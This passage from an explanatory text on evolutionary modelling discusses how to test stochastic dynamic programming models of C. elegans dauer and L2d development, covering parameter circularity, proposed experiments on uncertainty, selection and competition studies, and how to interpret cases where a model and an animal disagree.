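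A modeller who used 0.042 to test whether worms make the best number of sperm would have to conclude that they do. The gap between 200 and 327 could have been evidence against this, but the method used it to estimate the failure rate. Hutchinson and McNamara (2000), in *Ways to test stochastic dynamic programming models empirically*, warn that choosing parameters to make a model realistic shows only that the model is a possible explanation. Modellers then have to measure those parameters independently or confirm other predictions.

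The choice between L2 and L2d is a different trait, so using 0.042 there is not circular in the same way. But if the predicted threshold proved wrong, the cause could be either the worm's choice of form or the assumption about its sperm. Putting each estimate of the failure rate into the formulas from the worked case shows that the thresholds are also sensitive to that rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Failure rate per hour | L2 is better above this quality if the future is certain | L2 is better above this quality if uncertainty has no limit |
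|---|---|---|---|
| Larval growth | 0.064 | 0.16 dauers | 0.87 dauers |
| Egg-laying schedule | 0.068 | 0.14 dauers | 0.73 dauers |
| Sperm number | 0.042 | 0.30 dauers | 2.4 dauers |
| Sperm number, other data | 0.027 | 0.46 dauers | 5.6 dauers |

One could get an independent estimate by placing young larvae on rotting fruit outdoors and counting how many reach each later stage.

### Tests of whether worms respond to uncertainty

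Avery proposed two experiments that do not depend on the exact failure rate. Both compare the early choice between L2 and L2d with the later choice between L3 and dauer. The model predicts that uncertainty affects the early choice more than the later one, because only the early choice determines whether the larva can still become either an L3 or a dauer. Showing that uncertainty affects the early choice would not be enough to test this, since it probably affects every developmental decision to some extent.

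One experiment would give some larvae a constant, low density of food from hatching, and alternate others between no food and plenty. The experimenter would adjust the timing until the same fraction of each group became dauers, so that conditions seemed equally good to both on average. If worms use past variation to judge future uncertainty, more of the second group should become L2d larvae. For example, 40 per cent of the first group might become L2d larvae, and half of those dauers, compared with 60 per cent and a third in the second group. Each group would then have 20 per cent dauers, but more worms in the second would have kept the option of becoming dauers.

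Periods without food might also leave larvae with smaller reserves or slow their growth, so an experimenter would need to check that the two groups were in similar condition when they made the early choice. Otherwise, a difference in condition could be mistaken for a response to uncertainty.

The other experiment tests whether worms learn about uncertainty from one another's chemical signals. The experimenter would collect the liquid medium from well-fed, uncrowded worms and from starved, crowded, overheated ones. Medium from the first group should favour reproductive growth, while medium from the second should favour L2d larvae and dauers. A mixture of the two would suggest that conditions vary, so it should push larvae towards L2d more strongly than it pushes L2d larvae towards becoming dauers.

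### Selecting for dauers

Experiments on dauers can be relevant to the model without testing its central prediction. In *The evolution of plasticity of dauer larva developmental arrest*, Diaz and Viney (2015) asked how readily dauer formation evolves. They started with a genetically diverse population derived from 16 wild strains and raised larvae with either scarce or plentiful food, with or without a pheromone that induces dauers. Each treatment had ten plates per generation, with about 1,000 larvae on each. They then selected the dauers by applying a detergent that dauers survive, and used the survivors as parents of the next generation.

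After five generations, they made five inbred lines from each population and tested them without the pheromone.

| Conditions during selection | Dauers when food was scarce | Dauers when food was plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 19% | 10% |
| Scarce food | 14% | 2% |
| Plentiful food | 56% | 14% |
| Scarce food and pheromone | 78% | 51% |
| Plentiful food and pheromone | 89% | 42% |

Dauer formation can therefore evolve quickly. Diaz and Viney also concluded that only selection with plentiful food and pheromone made worms more responsive to food, but the evidence for this is weaker. The lines selected in plentiful food alone differed almost as much between the two tests, by 42 percentage points compared with 47. The researchers also pooled the offspring from all ten plates in every generation, so each treatment produced only one evolving population, and some of the differences could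 be due to chance.

The experiment does not show whether worms maximise reproductive value, because the researchers let only dauers breed. They also did not record whether each larva became an L2 or an L2d, or vary how predictable conditions were.

Worms from the selected lines also reproduced earlier. They had about as many offspring as unselected worms, roughly 200 each, but produced about 80 per cent of them early in their reproductive lives, compared with a third for unselected worms. In a growing population, reproducing earlier would raise the reproductive value of a newborn.

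### Competition between species

In *Dormancy promotes coexistence in fluctuating environments* (2024), Jones, Bundus and colleagues studied worms that differ in how often they become dauers. They used four strains of *C. elegans*: a normal one, one that forms more dauers, one that forms almost no dauers and one that responds poorly to the pheromone. The competitor was a related species, *C. briggsae*. They grew the worms at 15, 22 and 27°C, with four replicates of each combination, and measured their growth and the proportion that had become dauers when the food ran out.

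The researchers used measurements from worms grown without the other species to simulate competition on 15 rotting fruits in succession. Whenever the food ran out, only dauers reached the next fruit. Each fruit could be at any of three temperatures, and the researchers simulated all 14,348,907 possible sequences. The strain that formed extra dauers coexisted with *C. briggsae* to the end in 67 per cent of sequences. The normal strain did so in fewer than 0.1 per cent, and the strain that responded poorly to the pheromone did so in none.

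The worms in the experiment lived at constant temperatures while their populations grew, so the results for fluctuating conditions come from the simulation. The simulation also assumes that every non-dauer worm dies between fruits, so a strain without dauers is certain to disappear. Within those limits, Jones and colleagues show that a higher rate of dauer formation can help one species persist alongside another.

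Strains can coexist without having the best decision rule. One would have to compete the *C. elegans* strains against one another to find out which rate of dauer formation is favoured by selection. Each strain in the simulation also had a fixed proportion of dauers at each temperature, so the results do not show whether worms do better by responding to uncertainty.

### When the model and the animal disagree

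If an animal does not behave as a model predicts, and the modeller has ruled out numerical faults, the model may have left out part of the animal's state. Hutchinson and McNamara describe how, in some winters, Soay sheep that bred were more likely to survive than non-breeding sheep of the same age and weight class. Breeding is unlikely to have helped them survive, so they were probably in better condition in some way that age and weight did not reflect. A model based on age and weight alone would wrongly imply that the sheep that did not breed had made a mistake.

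The model may also be wrong about what the animal knows. Suppose an experimenter provides more food. If the animal treats this as a brief opportunity, it should search harder while the food lasts, even if that is dangerous, but if it treats the change as permanent, it can search less and stay safer. The prediction therefore depends on what the animal's past experience, or that of its ancestors, has prepared it to expect. Animals in a laboratory, for example, may still behave as if there were predators.

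When animals with apparently identical information make different choices, they may be hedging against shared risk, or their states may differ in some hidden way. One could distinguish these explanations by making some animals take the other option and following them over many years. If a hidden difference explains their choices, animals forced to switch should do worse on average. If the population is hedging at the best proportion, switching a few animals should not change their average success relative to the population, although it would affect their success in any particular year.

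Finally, the animal may follow a simple rule that works well enough. To check this, the modeller can put the animal's actual rule into the model and calculate how much reproductive value the animal loses by following it. If the loss is large, an error in the model is the more likely explanation. A small loss may be impossible to measure directly. If 50 per cent of animals survive under one rule and 50.5 per cent under another, each group would need about 80,000 animals for the difference to be twice its standard error.

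The simple rule also has to make predictions that could turn out wrong, because otherwise a modeller could excuse almost any failure by saying the animal's rule is good enough. For example, a worm with a fixed threshold for environment quality should become an L2d equally often in Avery's constant and alternating food, provided both seem equally good on average, while a worm that responds to uncertainty should do so more often when the food alternates.
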